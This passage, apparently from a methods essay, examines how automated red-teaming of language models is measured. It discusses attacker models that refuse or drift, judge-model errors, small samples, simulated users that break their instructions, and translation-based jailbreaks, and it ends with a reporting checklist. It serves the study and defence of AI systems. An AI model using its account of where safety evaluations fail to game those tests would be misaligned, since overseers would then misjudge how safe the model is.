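The refusals occurred in two conversations, so even if every lost attack had worked, Gemini's total would have risen from one success to at most three. At the overall rate of 3.6 percent per real attack, three more attacks would have added about 0.1 successes on average.

The small sample matters far more. Four successes in 15 conversations give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 52 percent (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). The intervals for single targets are wider, at 12 to 77 percent for Claude and 4 to 62 percent for each of the other two, so there is too little data to rank the three models. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the method assumes the conversations are independent. All three targets faced the same five objectives, and one objective accounted for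 two of the four successes.

### The attacker's share of the result

How often an attacker refuses depends partly on the model it started from. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker refused 25.27 percent of the time when it started from Llama 3.1 8B, and 7.21 percent when it started from a version of Llama with its refusal behaviour removed. The researchers saw no such refusals with Qwen models. If each attack had a 5 percent chance of success and the attacker refused a quarter of the time, the measured rate of at least one success in ten rounds would be 32 percent instead of 40.

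An attacker that never refuses can still be too weak for its target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, using attackers trained not to refuse. More capable models made better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The value of p therefore depends on the attacker as well as the target. *ADVERSA* used an attacker built on a 2024 model against frontier models from about two years later, so its low success rate may partly reflect that gap.

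### Evidence from simulated users

Researchers who test AI agents with simulated customers have measured this kind of bias more thoroughly. An agent's score depends on the simulated user it is paired with. GPT-4o, for example, solved 74.6 percent of tasks for one simulated user and 57.4 percent for a more realistic one. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

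Jain and Sandhu also checked whether each simulated customer had followed its private instructions. In 24.4 percent of the agent's successes, the customer had broken at least one. Most often the customer volunteered information before the agent asked for it, which barely affected the success rate but saved the agent about one tool call per successful task. Customers abandoned their goal less often, but when they did, the agent's success rate was about 52 percentage points lower.

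Attacker drift is most similar to a customer giving up its goal, but it has the opposite effect on the score. When a customer gives up, the agent usually fails the task, so somebody is likely to investigate. An attacker giving up is less likely to be noticed because the target passes the safety test.

Other faults in simulated users do make the tested model look better. *ARGUS* (2026) found that with ordinary simulators, 48.1 to 60.6 percent of an agent's successes came in dialogues where the simulated user broke its rules, for instance by revealing key information early or accepting any compromise. Its own simulator reduced the share to 33.6 percent. These figures include dialogues where the violation may not have affected the outcome.

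A model can also play a simulated role quite reliably. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an agent's main score had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across different models simulating the user, and a manual review found 4 wrong replies out of 312. The simulated user seems mostly to answer the agent's questions, which is much closer to an assistant's normal work than attacking is.

Matching human results on average isn't enough to validate a simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States work with an agent on 18 shopping tasks that simulated users had already done. The agent's average success rate was 45.2 percent with people and 50 percent with the simulator. But on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with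 the simulator, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with people. Some of the difference on the always-failed tasks is chance, since tasks chosen for five failures out of five tend to have better results when repeated. Still, anyone comparing an attacker model with human red-teamers should compare their results on each objective separately.

### Why dropping lost rounds isn't enough

One correction is to leave out invalid rounds and report successes per valid attack. Medical researchers likewise have to decide whether to exclude trial patients who don't take their assigned treatment. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, warns that excluding these patients can introduce bias, particularly if the groups differ in how often or why patients deviate. *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects* (Cole, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) explains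 that simply excluding them avoids this bias if deviations are completely random within each group.

An attacker's failures to attack probably aren't random. Suppose a test has 100 rounds on an easy objective, where attacks succeed 10 percent of the time, and 100 on a hard one, where they succeed 2 percent of the time. An attacker that attacked in every round would succeed in 6 percent of them. If the attacker instead attacks in every easy round but only 40 hard ones, we'd expect 10 successes on the easy objective and 0.8 on the hard one. Dropping the 60 rounds without an attack gives 10.8/140, or 7.7 percent, which makes the target look too vulnerable. Counting them as failures gives 10.8/200, or 5.4 percent, which in this case is closer to the correct 6 percent.

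Calculating the rate for each objective separately and then averaging gives the correct 6 percent if the lost rounds on each objective were otherwise like the rest. But if the attacker tends to refuse right after the target firmly refuses, the lost rounds are the ones where an attack was least likely to work. Having the attacker retry until it produces a valid message avoids some of this bias, as long as the report includes the number of retries.

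### Errors by the judge

A judge model's mistakes can hide an attacker's failures. The earlier attacker, with r = 0.7 and p = 0.05, should score 30 percent over ten rounds. If the judge also mistakes 2 percent of harmless replies for compliance, the measured rate rises to 43 percent. That is close to the 40 percent a working attacker would score, but only because the judge's mistakes happen to roughly offset the attacker's failures.

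Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for a single attempt:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the paper's example, two targets both have α = 0.5, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each target's replies correctly. But the first target's measured success rate is 0.60, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, while the second's is 0.46, with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. Validating a judge on pooled replies from several models would miss this difference in error rates.

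The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. The attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time when judged by a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent when judged by a model that scored how useful the reply was. In 31 of the 50 replies they inspected from one target model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

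Judges also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. When three general chat models flagged a reply as a successful attack, they were usually right, with a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but they caught only 6 to 65 percent of the replies that people labeled successful. The paper recommends correcting the success rate for precision, which removes false alarms but doesn't restore missed successes. A correction also needs the judge's recall, the share of real successes it catches. If a judge flags 10 replies with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, about 9 of those are real and the true total is about 30.

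Using several judges helps only to a limited extent, because they can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 were. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. The set leaves out replies that the first judge considered safe, including most plain refusals, so these judges would be right far more often in an ordinary test. All three judges in *ADVERSA* agreed on its four successes, which is reassuring, but human review of those four replies would be better evidence.

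### What a sound report records

| What to record | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|
| Attacker refusals and messages that never reached the target | Count the attacks each target really faced |
| Whether each message still pursues the objective | Detect drift and estimate r |
| Successes per valid attack and per planned round, for each objective | See how much the result depends on the treatment of lost rounds |
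| Valid attacks and successes in each round | Distinguish a target that resists late attacks from an attacker that has stopped making them |
| Several runs with different random seeds | Estimate how much of the result is chance |
| Results from more than one attacker | See whether a low rate reflects one attacker's weaknesses |
| The judge's precision and recall for each target | Correct for judging errors |

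The check on each message is the hardest to get right. Jain and Sandhu's method is a useful model because every criterion must quote the simulated user's instructions, and the agent's success doesn't count towards the score. A check on an attacker should likewise ignore the target's reply. Otherwise, it may label attacks invalid just because they failed. It should also take the attacker's earlier messages into account, so that a harmless opening can count as part of a plan.

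Researchers also need to validate the check itself. In Jain and Sandhu's telephone-support tasks, simulated customers failed to take a required action in 54 conversations, and 23 of those still passed every criterion. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users' behaviour and found that the evaluation methods from four earlier studies detected at most six. Researchers could test an attacker check the same way, by inserting thank-you messages and quiet changes of subject into transcripts of working attacks.

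Reviewing thousands of transcripts is practical. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that looked for problems such as refusals and faulty tool use. It's best to review transcripts before publishing any scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent, supplied with a well-known benchmark, whose prompt contained some of the benchmark's own examples. Log analysis revealed this only after the evaluation was complete.

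A test should also include a baseline that can't drift or refuse, such as sending the plain request as many times as the attacker model is allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 160 requests. At a high temperature, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 attempts, although some were fairly harmless. If an attacker model does worse than simple repetition, its low success rate is weak evidence that the target is safe.

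A study with good records still needs a large sample. It takes about 350 independent conversations per target to distinguish a true rate of 40 percent from one of 30 percent, with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations in total but couldn't afford to run them.
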